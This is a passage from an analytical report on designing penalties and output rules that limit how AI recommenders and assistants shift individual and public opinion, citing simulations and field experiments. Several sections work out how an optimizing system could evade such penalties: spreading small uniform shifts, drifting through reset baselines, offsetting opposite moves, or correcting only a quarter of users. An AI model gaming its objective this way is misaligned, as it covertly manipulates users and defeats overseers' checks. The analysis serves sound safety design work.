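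For a given shift in mean opinion, a squared penalty on individual change is also smallest when everyone moves by the same amount, because the mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean and equals it only when all the changes are equal. So if a system gains from moving mean opinion by some fixed amount, it minimizes the penalty by moving each person by that amount, which is the pattern individuals are least likely to notice.

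A heavier weight on the squared penalty can't stop the drift completely either. Suppose moving everyone by δ adds g·δ to the system's reward and subtracts a penalty of λ·δ². The system does best at δ = g/(2λ), which gets smaller as λ grows but never reaches zero. If the penalty is λ·|δ| instead, the system does best at zero whenever λ is larger than g. This is because the absolute penalty grows at the full rate λ even for tiny moves, while the squared penalty is close to zero for them.

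### Measuring one person and measuring 40,000

Designers who avoid tolerances and squares still have to measure opinions. Much of the theory assumes that opinions are already known. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024), for example, assumes the recommender knows every user's opinion because it can estimate it from clicks and comments. In practice, estimates from clicks are rough, and so are a person's answers to a short survey, which may differ from one week to the next for no particular reason.

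Say that the error in measuring one person's shift is 0.5 standard deviations. A true shift of 0.05 is a tenth of that. A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of the people who haven't changed at all will flag 5.1 percent of the people who have changed by this much, so it is useless for finding them. But suppose an experiment gives the system to 20,000 people and withholds it from another 20,000. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

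0.5 × √(2/20,000) = 0.005

and the shift of 0.05 is ten times as large. No statistician would doubt it. The calculation assumes that the researchers ask people before and after, so that the 0.5 covers everything that varies in the measured change. If they asked only afterward, the differences that already existed between people would add to the noise, and the shift would be about 4.5 standard errors, which is still clear.

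Collecting data on more people doesn't fix a per-user sum of absolute changes, because noise makes everyone appear to have changed. With an error of 0.5, the average measured change is 0.399 when nobody has moved and 0.401 when everyone has moved by 0.05. With 20,000 people in each group, that difference is only about two thirds of a standard error, too small to detect, although the same data are enough to detect the shift in the population average.

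A defender of per-user penalties could average the signed changes first, so that the errors cancel, and then penalize each person by the group's average shift. That would work, but it is effectively a population penalty, and it loses the per-user approach's ability to detect reshuffles.

These measurement problems help explain why slow collective changes are easy to overlook. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that the effects of companion chatbots on relationships between people might become visible only over longer periods and at larger scales, which makes them harder to detect than direct harm to a user. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes a similar process in which people who rely on AI gradually check claims less, their families and friends pick up the habit, and the whole population's standards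 of evidence decline without frequent direct harm to anyone. Both papers describe what could happen and do not measure it. Only measurements of many people could confirm or rule out changes of this kind.

### Ten small steps toward the middle

The shifts described so far have all been in one direction. A narrowing of opinion can also escape a per-user penalty, especially when the designer updates the baseline.

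Suppose each new version of an assistant pulls everyone's opinion 5 percent of the way toward the center, perhaps because its answers tend toward a moderate summary of what people think. Before each release, the company compares the new version with the current one, so people's current opinions become the new baseline. In the first round, a person two standard deviations from the center moves 0.1 standard deviations, and everyone closer to the center moves less. With a tolerance of 0.1, the penalty is therefore zero for about 95 percent of people in the first round and for even more of them later, because the distances shrink.

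After ten rounds the spread of opinion is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

of what it was, a fall of about 40 percent. The person who started two standard deviations out is now at 1.2 and has moved 0.8 in total, eight times the tolerance. Originally about 1 person in 22 was more than two standard deviations from the center. Now about 1 in 1,200 is. Over the ten rounds, the average person has moved 0.32 standard deviations, and the penalty has charged for less than 1 percent of that.

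Squaring fails here as well, even without a tolerance. If the company measured everyone against their original opinions, the average squared change after ten rounds would be 0.161. If it resets the baseline each round and adds up the ten squared changes, the total is 0.016, about a tenth as much. Resetting would not weaken an absolute penalty with no tolerance, because each person always moves in the same direction and the ten penalties add up to the whole distance. But that works only if someone can measure changes as small as the first round's, which average 0.04.

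The 5 percent pull is a simplified version of a rule that other researchers use. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' mathematical model, an AI edit turns an opinion x into

m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where ν is the position that the AI treats as neutral and 1 − m is the strength of the pull toward it. The example above has m = 0.95 and puts ν at the public's center. If ν were half a standard deviation toward "for" instead, the ten rounds would narrow opinion by the same 40 percent and also move the average by 0.2. Because opinions would now be packed closer together, that move would take a tied vote to about 63 percent. The narrowing makes the same shift in the average count for more.

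The example exaggerates the narrowing because nothing in it pulls people back toward their original views. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, people keep some attachment to the opinions they started with, so the narrowing stops at some point. How far it goes in real life is an empirical question.

Resets can also defeat a population penalty. With a tolerance of 0.05 per round, the penalty would miss every step, because the distribution moves by 0.04 in the first round and by less in each later one. Its advantage is that it doesn't need to follow the same people over time. A company can compare this year's distribution of opinion with a survey from ten years ago, whereas a per-user penalty would need a record of what each user thought then. However, the difference would also reflect ten years of news, births and deaths.

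### Putting both penalties in one objective

The two kinds of penalty don't exclude each other. A designer could subtract both:

total reward = engagement − λ₁ · (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − bᵢ| − λ₂ · W₁(opinions now, baseline opinions)

The bound W₁ ≤ A makes the weights easy to interpret. When everyone keeps their place in the order, as in a drift, a narrowing or a split, W₁ equals A and the penalty is λ₁ + λ₂ for each unit of movement. When people trade places and the distribution stays the same, the penalty is only λ₁ per unit. So λ₁ is the penalty for changing a person, and λ₂ is an added penalty for change that alters public opinion. For the ten people in the earlier example, with both weights at 1 and no tolerance, the penalty would be 10 for the swap, 8 for the split, 6 for the drift and 5 for the narrowing. Raising λ₂ to 3 would give the split the largest penalty at 16, with the drift at 12 and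 the swap still at 10.

A randomized experiment can supply the second term, but the system chooses recommendations user by user, so the term must still be turned into a signal for each recommendation. When everyone's opinions are drifting the same way, moving one more person in that direction raises W₁ by that person's share, and moving someone back lowers it. The system could therefore be penalized or rewarded for each user, depending on which way the rest of the public has moved. Critics object to the reward because it encourages a system to push some people one way to offset shifts in others.

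The closest thing to this objective in print comes from Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. They treat a recommender as a controller that steers a network of users who influence one another and hold opinions on several connected topics. Leaving out the network, the cost that their recommender minimizes for one user on one topic is

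w_D·(x − b)² + w_P·x² + w_U·u² − w_E·x·u

where x is the user's opinion, b is what it would settle at without the recommender, and u is the slant of the recommended content. The first term charges for moving the person. The second is a penalty on polarization, and the third discourages very strong recommendations. The last one rewards engagement, which is high when the content leans the same way as the user.

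The weights decide whether this objective makes sense at all. For any given opinion x, the cheapest recommendation is u = w_E·x/(2w_U). Putting that back into the formula leaves x² multiplied by

w_D + w_P − w_E²/(4w_U)

plus terms that matter less and less as x grows. If this number is negative, more extreme opinions mean lower cost, and the recommender gains by pushing people outward. With an engagement weight of 2 and a weight of 1 on strong recommendations, the two penalties must add up to more than 1. Mariano and Frasca prove a general version, in which the smallest penalty weights on any user or topic must outweigh the largest engagement weight. When that holds, the recommender settles into a stable pattern. When it doesn't, users' attachment to their own beliefs may still keep things steady, but opinions can also grow without limit, or there may be no best recommendation to find.

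A follow-up by the same researchers, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), adds a penalty for content far from the user's current view, which helps a little. With an engagement weight of 4 and a weight of 1 on strong recommendations, the weights of the two original penalties must add up to more than 4. Adding the new penalty with a weight of 1 lowers that threshold to 3.5. The researchers also show that a recommender can fully minimize its objective and still leave opinions unstable, so a company couldn't treat good performance on the objective as evidence that the objective was safe.

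This objective combines two penalties, but neither is a population penalty of the kind that Rose's argument supports. Both are sums of squares over individual users, so both penalize small shifts spread evenly across many people too lightly. The polarization term doesn't compare the public with any baseline, and it is smallest when everyone holds the neutral opinion of zero. If the two penalties have equal weight, their sum is lowest when each person has moved halfway from their own baseline to neutral, which would cut the spread of opinion in half. A company that adopted this objective to limit polarization would reward its recommender for making people's opinions more alike.

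Other published objectives share some of these features. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) combines the click-through rate with a penalty on extreme opinions, and a single number sets the trade-off between them. Its recommender needs only click data, not a model of how opinions change. This is closer to a real platform's situation, but the method relies on users' opinions settling before the recommender acts again. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) mixes in content that differs from users' current views instead of using a penalty. In a simulation of 100 people over 30 steps, more of this content reduced both polarization and engagement.

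All of this work consists of mathematical models and simulations. None of these papers combines a per-user penalty and a distance between distributions in one objective, and none describes a deployed system that does. Platforms seldom publish everything that goes into their ranking, so outsiders might not know if a company had used such an objective.

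## The case for constraining what the system shows or says

Every penalty described so far needs estimates of what people think, both with the system and without it. Some researchers would leave opinions out of the objective and instead limit the system's outputs, meaning the posts a recommender shows or the answers an assistant gives. Platforms already log these outputs, so an auditor can count how many posts in a feed lean each way without guessing how the reader interpreted them, and can object before anyone's opinion has changed. Limiting outputs also doesn't require anyone to define manipulation or decide how much a person may change.

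The drawback is that a limit on outputs doesn't guarantee anything about opinion. It helps only to the extent that it also limits the outputs' effect on people, which depends a lot on which limit the designer picks.

### Variety and proportion

A common choice is to reward variety within each person's list. The recommender picks the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ)·(total predicted value of the items) + λ·(average dissimilarity between pairs of items)

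where λ sets how much predicted value the system gives up for variety. Take a list of ten films, each either a romance or an action film, and count a pair as dissimilar if the genres differ. A list of ten romances has no dissimilar pairs out of 45. An even split has 25, which is the maximum, so the variety term favors five of each whatever the viewer likes.

Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, argues that someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get about 70 percent romance and 30 percent action, a property he calls calibration. Recommenders trained for accuracy tend not to achieve this. If all the system knows about this viewer is the 70–30 split, always guessing romance is right 70 percent of the time, while guessing in proportion is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The most accurate list is therefore all romance and leaves out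 action films.

Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

C = Σ p(g)·log( p(g) / q(g) )

Here p(g) is the share of genre g in the person's history, q(g) is its share in the recommended list, and the sum runs over genres. Steck mixes 1 percent of p into q so that the formula still works when a genre is missing from the list. The recommender then maximizes (1 − λ)·(total predicted value) − λ·C. For the viewer above, the two measures rank lists differently:

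| List of ten films | Dissimilar pairs, out of 45 | Calibration distance C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romance, 0 action | 0 | 1.13 |
| 9 romance, 1 action | 9 | 0.15 |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 21 | 0 |
| 5 romance, 5 action | 25 | 0.08 |

The divergence is especially sensitive to small interests. Showing someone a genre 1 percent of the time when they watch it 2 percent of the time adds about twenty times as much to the divergence as showing it 49 percent of the time when they watch it half the time.

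If 90 percent of the articles a person reads are right-leaning, calibration would stop a news feed from showing them only right-leaning articles. It would also keep the feed at 90 percent, even if an earlier version of the feed had pushed the reader there from 60 percent. Steck acknowledges that calibration doesn't help anyone out of a filter bubble, a feed that shows people only what they already like. To address this, he suggests mixing another set of proportions into the target, such as the average over all users. With a weight of 0.2 on that average, every reader's target would move a fifth of the way toward it. The targets would then differ 20 percent less from person to person, so some individual feeds would become more varied because the feeds as a whole would become more alike.

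### Bridging and Community Notes

Bridging ranks content higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes on posts that may mislead and rate one another's notes. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Meta's Community Notes has a similar rule, which requires people who disagreed about earlier notes to agree on the new one.

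To apply the rule, X predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains the terms. μ is raters' general tendency to approve of notes, and i_u is how lenient rater u is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is large when the two match. The note's own helpfulness, i_n, is the approval that remains. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the fitting procedure penalizes large values of i_n and i_u five times as heavily as large values of f_n and f_u (weights of 0.15 and 0.03). It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever it can, and a note gets a high i_n only if shared viewpoint can't explain its support.

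Suppose 70 percent of raters are on the left, at f_u = −1, and 30 percent are on the right, at +1. None is unusually lenient, and μ is 0.2. Every left-wing rater approves of note A and no right-wing rater does. Note B wins over 70 percent of each camp. Both notes have 70 percent approval, so a simple vote would treat them alike. Count approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, hold the raters' numbers fixed, and choose i_n and f_n to minimize the average squared error plus the two penalties:

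| Note | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Helpfulness i_n | Slant f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0.26 | −0.50 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0.42 | −0.03 |

X publishes a note when i_n reaches 0.40, so B appears and A doesn't. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) adds that the slant must have an absolute value below 0.5, a condition A also narrowly fails. The cut-off for counting a note as "not helpful" is −0.08 in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* but −0.05 in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026).

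The example simplifies the real procedure, which has to estimate the raters' viewpoints from the same ratings. That step weakens the claim that output limits need no model of minds, because bridging needs a crude one that places each person at a point on a line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one dimension to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, and that it expects to add more as its data grow. Until then, a note with broad support on both sides of the main divide can appear even if it offends a group that the line doesn't distinguish, such as religious people in both parties.

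### Staying close to the feed people chose

Variety, calibration and bridging all require someone to decide what a good feed looks like. A regulator in the United States would face three legal obstacles in doing so. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post, the First Amendment makes it hard to define unacceptable content by law, and companies can keep their ranking algorithms as trade secrets. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, try to get around these obstacles by letting each user supply the standard, a "baseline feed" of the content they would see without filtering. On X, it could be a chronological timeline of posts from the accounts the user follows. A platform may rank posts and add advertisements or suggestions, as long as the result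 stays close to that user's baseline.

As in Cen and Shah's audit of paired users, the feeds are "close" if they would lead a person to much the same decisions. The test is also similar, except that the auditor gives the same input to the platform's algorithm and the baseline algorithm, then shuffles the two feeds so as not to know which is which. The platform fails if the feeds differ by too much for any input.

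Unlike in the earlier audit, the auditor sets each user's false-alarm rate low enough to keep the chance of any false alarm across all users low, which makes the test more lenient. With 50 posts in each feed and 1,000 users, keeping that chance at about 5 percent raises the limit on the difference in average slant from 0.39 to 0.81 times the spread of slants within a feed.

Cen and colleagues find, as Cen and Shah did, that the audit encourages variety within feeds and that under certain conditions compliance leaves the platform no worse off. The main limitation they acknowledge is that if someone follows conspiracy theorists, their baseline includes conspiracy theories, so the audit will let the platform keep showing them. The rule would still protect Bob, who disliked conspiracy theories until his feed converted him, as long as he didn't start following their authors.

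### Two experiments on real feeds

None of this establishes that changing outputs changes people. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested that on American users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds on a desktop computer and reordered or replaced posts before they appeared. The final sample was 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of five rankers, three of which they had chosen through a competition:

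- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that a Google classifier scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that went against type, such as a conservative defending abortion rights.
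- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, a quarter of them drawn from the left, a quarter from the right and half from the middle, up to 15 percent of the feed.

The researchers measured the main outcome, affective polarization, by combining ratings of each party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The table gives the effect of each ranker relative to the control group, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

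| Ranker | Affective polarization (standard deviations) | Time on the three platforms (minutes per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.26 (−0.55 to 0.04) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.06 (−0.34 to 0.23) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.30) |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.30 (−0.59 to −0.02) |
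| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.03 (−0.36 to 0.30) |
| All five together | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.19 (−0.40 to 0.03) |

All five estimates for polarization are negative, but only two are clearly different from zero, and the experiment was too small to show which ranker works best. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side fell by 1.5 points from about 40. The interval for this change runs from −3.0 to 0.1, so it is less certain than the change in the combined index. Stray and colleagues equate the drop with reversing around two and a half years of rising polarization. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy across parties or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations (0.014 to 0.062), mostly because of Add News and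 Challenging Stereotypes. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that the rankers affected who dropped out.

Platforms care most about engagement, and here the results varied by site. Pooled across the rankers, daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (0.11 to 0.62) and by 0.20 on Reddit (0.05 to 0.34), but rose by 0.32 on X (0.17 to 0.47). People spent about 5.5, 1.8 and 3 minutes a day on the three sites, so time changed by roughly 7 to 11 percent. The pooled time figures are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers alone, and a plain average of the five separate estimates for X is only 0.13 minutes, so the other three rankers probably contributed little to the gain on X. Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute.

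The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons: the extension didn't work on phones, less polarized people share less polarizing material, and creators would adapt to the new ranking. Some team members are building open-source recommenders for people on the social network Bluesky.

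A narrower rule had a somewhat larger effect in less time. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Science*, describes two parallel ten-day experiments with a total of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. After three days without changes, one experiment moved hostile posts down the feed for a week, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. The other added more hostile posts to the feed, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

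People who saw less of the hostile content felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group did (0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more of it felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). A modest increase thus had about as large an effect as near-total removal, though the intervals are wide. About three quarters of participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X. In their preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a news report on the *Science* version, says that people who saw less of the hostile content spent a little less time on X and gave fewer likes.

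These experiments support output rules by showing that a rule about posts can change how people feel about each other. They also support measuring opinion, because nobody could have known from the feeds alone that Add News would lower polarization while Diverse Approval would do so little. The researchers had to ask people, and a company choosing among rules would have to do the same. Neither experiment's main outcomes included positions on policy, so they can't show whether the rankers also moved opinion on issues such as taxes or abortion.

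### The same varied list for everyone

A rule applied to one feed at a time can't account for what the feeds have in common. Suppose one platform shows every user the same ten articles, each from a different outlet. Each feed is as varied as it can be, but the public as a whole reads only ten articles. Another platform gives each user ten articles from a single outlet but spreads its users over a hundred outlets. A diversity term applied to each feed would score the first platform higher, even though the second platform's users collectively read ten times as many outlets and, if users of different outlets never see the same article, a hundred times as many articles.

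Diverse Approval comes close to the first of these platforms. Its rule was that each post should appeal to both parties, and it drew the replacements from one pool shared by all its users. Its users therefore saw political posts that were more balanced than before and also more alike. There is a separate empirical literature on whether AI systems in general widen individual lists while narrowing what the public sees as a whole.

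Audits against a baseline feed have a similar gap, because they test each user separately. Suppose a platform tilts every feed toward "for" by a tenth of the spread of slants within a feed. With 50 posts per feed, the random error in one comparison is twice as large as the tilt. Under the limit of 0.81, the platform would pass an audit of 1,000 users about 83 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for a platform with no tilt. An auditor who averaged the signed differences over 20,000 users would easily detect the tilt, which would be about 70 times the standard error.

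The tilt could matter, too. In Lanzetti and colleagues' model, a user who keeps a fifth of their original leaning takes on four fifths of any lasting tilt in the feed. If slants within a feed vary about as much as opinions do among the public, the tilt would move everyone by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to turn a tied vote into about 53 to 47. Output rules can address this by also limiting the average tilt across all feeds. This limit is the counterpart of a population penalty and needs no survey.

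*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* warns that a rule enforced separately at each step may fail, because users' reactions become the data for the next step and can bring the imbalance back. It favors building the goal into an objective that covers a longer period.

### Balanced answers from an assistant

An assistant usually gives one answer, so there is no list to diversify. The equivalent rule would require the assistant to treat the two sides of a contested question alike and not to change the slant of a text that a user asks it to edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran a check of this kind on nine language models, scoring texts before and after editing without needing information about anyone's opinions. Most of the models would have failed it on most topics.

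Even a system that passed a test of even-handedness would change opinion. Add News had a balanced mix of sources and still changed how people felt about the parties. Suppose each even-handed answer from an assistant pulls people a tenth of the way toward a neutral midpoint, which is also the line between supporting and opposing a policy. Suppose also that the public leans "for" by half a standard deviation. Nobody crosses the line, so a vote would come out the same. But average support falls by 0.05 standard deviations, and the share of people more than two standard deviations toward "for" drops from 6.7 to about 4.3 percent, a loss of more than a third of the policy's strongest supporters.

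Choosing the midpoint also requires judgment. On whether a vaccine is safe, an answer halfway between the two camps would misinform people, and an accurate one would deliberately move opinion. To leave average opinion unchanged, a company would have to measure public opinion and center its answers on the view the public already holds. Even then, the range of opinion would narrow by a tenth.

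## The case against steering by the distribution of opinion

Critics of penalizing shifts in public opinion argue that an assistant that centers its answers on what the public already believes will also preserve the public's mistakes. Opinion should change when people learn something, but the penalty is the same whether the change comes from learning or manipulation. Critics also object that somebody has to choose which distribution to protect, and that this person or company would then have power over what everyone else thinks.

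### A mass change worth having

Psychologists have long regarded belief in conspiracy theories as nearly immune to evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether a chatbot could change such beliefs. American participants described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who leaned toward believing their statement. They randomly assigned some to three rounds of conversation with the model, instructed to answer the person's own evidence and talk them out of the theory. The others talked with it about an unrelated subject. The conversations took 8.4 minutes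 on average.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more (13.8 to 19.7) among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more (10.1 to 14.7). Belief started at a little over 80 in the first experiment, so the conversations reduced it by about a fifth. Of the people who had them, 27 percent ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The researchers contacted the first group again after 10 days and after two months and found no significant rebound. Belief in a standard list of 15 conspiracy theories also fell, by 3 points.

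Those figures come from the original manuscript, which has since needed a correction. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a code-merging error added extra rows to the published dataset and that the analysis hadn't applied the screening rules as the paper described them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset, posted in September 2026, has 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report a reduction of about 20 percent that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

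Other follow-ups had similar results. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a test with 955 people, the effect also held when participants thought they were talking to a human. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reduced false beliefs about the 2020 election among 1,802 Republicans in *Dialogues on Democracy*, with the largest drops among the firmest believers. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found an effect on antisemitic theories, one of the oldest families of conspiracy theories, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can also counter emerging theories.

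Suppose that half the public believed some theory and that everyone who did had this conversation. The public's mean belief would fall by about 8.4 points, so the Wasserstein distance would be at least 8.4. The drift that turned a tied vote into a four-point win was a single point. A population penalty would therefore be more than eight times as large for the debunking as for the drift. A per-user penalty would also apply to the debunking, but a designer could waive it for any user who asks the assistant to test a belief. It is hard to see who could make that request for the public as a whole.

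Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told language models, which had permission to lie, to argue for or against the theory. The models raised belief substantially as well as lowering it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that misled them as more informative and more collaborative.

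This result is a problem for any penalty on movement in opinion. A distance between distributions has no sign, so the penalty for misleading a million people is the same as for correcting a million people by the same amount. Penalizing the square of each person's change would be worse, because debunking produced more large changes than misleading did. A system trained on users' approval would, if anything, favor the misleading conversations.

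A rule about outputs did separate the two. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed the models to provide only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. A critic can reasonably conclude that designers should regulate the accuracy of what a system tells people and leave the resulting opinions alone. The main thing this leaves out is influence without false statements, such as consistently mentioning some true facts and omitting others.

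### Protecting whatever people think now

A movement for an unpopular cause needs the distribution of opinion to change, so a penalty on any change helps the movement's opponents, even if nobody designed it to.

A penalty on shifts in public opinion most favors assistants that keep opinion from changing when shifts are measured from launch day, the kind of baseline that gave the sushi robot an incentive to interfere. Suppose new evidence about a policy comes out, and over five years people who don't use an assistant move 6 points toward supporting the policy. One assistant leaves its users to move the same 6 points. A second pushes its users further, and they move 7. A third plays down the evidence, and its users move only 2. The penalties are 6, 7 and 2, so the assistant that played down the evidence gets the best score.

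The usual reply is to penalize only the shift the system caused. Compared with people who don't use them, the three assistants caused shifts of 0, 1 and 4, and the one that played down the evidence now gets the worst score. This answers the objection for changes in the wider world, but a population penalty then needs a holdout group (people kept off the system for comparison) or some substitute for one.

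It doesn't help when the system itself is the source of the learning. Take a factual question that the whole public gets wrong. An assistant earns a reward equal to s, the share of the public it corrects, and pays a squared population penalty of 2s². Its total is

s − 2s²

which is highest at s = 1/4. The assistant does best by correcting a quarter of the public and then giving evasive answers to everyone else who asks. With a penalty proportional to s, it would correct everyone if the penalty's weight were below 1 and nobody if it were above. In the squared case, whether someone gets a straight answer depends on how many strangers have already had one. A per-user penalty, whatever its other faults, doesn't do that.

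Designers should probably exempt factual questions. But then somebody has to decide which questions are factual, and the dispute about conspiracy theories is partly about that.

### Who sets the target

Cen and colleagues, who proposed auditing platforms against the feed each user chose, give the best-developed version of the argument about power. They call any single standard of acceptable content a "global baseline", and their examples include a rule that half of every user's election content must lean left and half right. They write that such "bright lines" move authority from social media companies to lawmakers, "bypassing users entirely." They want rules that increase "user agency" instead.

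Their argument concerns what people see, and a target for the distribution of opinion goes further because it concerns what people conclude. They describe how companies facing bans on misinformation remove innocent posts along with the forbidden ones to be safe. An opinion target creates the same incentive. A company fined whenever public opinion shifted would have reason to show less of anything persuasive, including accurate reporting.

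The fear that companies will steer opinion is plausible. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok adds context to other people's posts. They ran X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and classified the 1,170 claims Grok generated. The claims supported the post's stance more often when the post was pro-life, by 24 percentage points (9 to 38). The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the one that called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", there was no statistically significant bias. So one sentence in a prompt was enough to bias the context on a contested subject, although the audit covered a small set of posts from 2016 and didn't measure readers' opinions.

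Defenders of population penalties can use the same audit to support their position. Companies already influence opinion, through engagement targets and through sentences like that one, and nobody elected them to do it. Limiting how far a system may move the public reduces that power.

The reply is strongest for a penalty whose baseline is what people would have thought without the system, because estimating that baseline doesn't require a view of what they ought to think. It is weaker for a penalty on polarization or extremity. A term that is smallest when everyone is neutral, like the one in Mariano and Frasca's objective, sets a target, and the designer has to define neutral. Even with the first kind of penalty, someone chooses which topics to measure and how to weight them. Those choices can be political, as they would be if a company tracked opinion on gun control but not on its own taxes.

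A company could avoid much of this by leaving the population penalty out of training and using the measured shift to trigger a review instead. If the shift passed some threshold, people outside the product team would look at what the system had been telling users and decide whether the change came from accurate information. They would presumably approve the debunking conversations and stop the ones that promoted conspiracy theories, even if both shifted opinion equally. The drawback is that opinion has already moved by the time a review starts. The reviewers would also hold some of the authority that critics worry about, but they would have to give reasons for each decision, whereas a training penalty is applied without any case-by-case explanation.

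### Moving ten more people to cancel the first ten

Training with a population penalty also creates an incentive to offset one shift in opinion with another. A system that moves ten people to the right because doing so raises engagement can cancel the penalty by moving ten other people equally far to the left. This restores the mean, but the system has now changed twenty people instead of ten.

Some penalties let the system offset one shift in opinion with an opposite one, but which penalties do so depends on whom it moves the second time. Suppose 100 people are on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), with 50 at 45 and 50 at 55, and the system moves ten people from 45 to 55. It can offset this by moving ten others from 45 to 35, or by moving ten of the people who began at 55 to 45, which restores the original distribution.

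| Measure | Ten moved right | Plus ten moved outward | Plus ten moved into the vacated places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the standard deviation | −0.1 | +1.7 | 0 |
| Share of people right of 50 (originally 50%) | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average move per person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A penalty on the mean is zero for either offset. A penalty on the Wasserstein distance doubles for the outward one, and a penalty on vote shares also detects it. Every population penalty is zero for the last column, because the final distribution is identical to the original. A stricter measure only narrows the choice of people to move, and in a public of millions, a system would seldom have trouble finding someone at the right starting point.

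Raising the penalty's weight doesn't help. Suppose the system gets 3 units of reward for each person it moves right and loses 1 for each person it moves left, because those users enjoy the feed less. The penalty subtracts 5 for each person's worth of net movement. Without the penalty, the system moves ten people right and gets 30. With the penalty, that plan yields 30 − 50 = −20, but moving ten right and ten left yields 30 − 10 = 20, so the system does that. The penalty doubles the number of people whose opinions change, and a weight of 500 would give the same result.

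Adding a per-user penalty can remove the incentive to make offsetting moves. If the system also loses q for each person it moves, a pair of opposite moves has a net reward of 3 − 1 − 2q, which is negative once q is above 1. Without the population penalty, q would have to exceed 3 to stop the system from moving people right. Using both penalties can therefore prevent both the drift and the offset with a per-user penalty a third as large, which leaves more room for an assistant to change one person's mind for good reasons. This is a practical argument for the combined objective described earlier.

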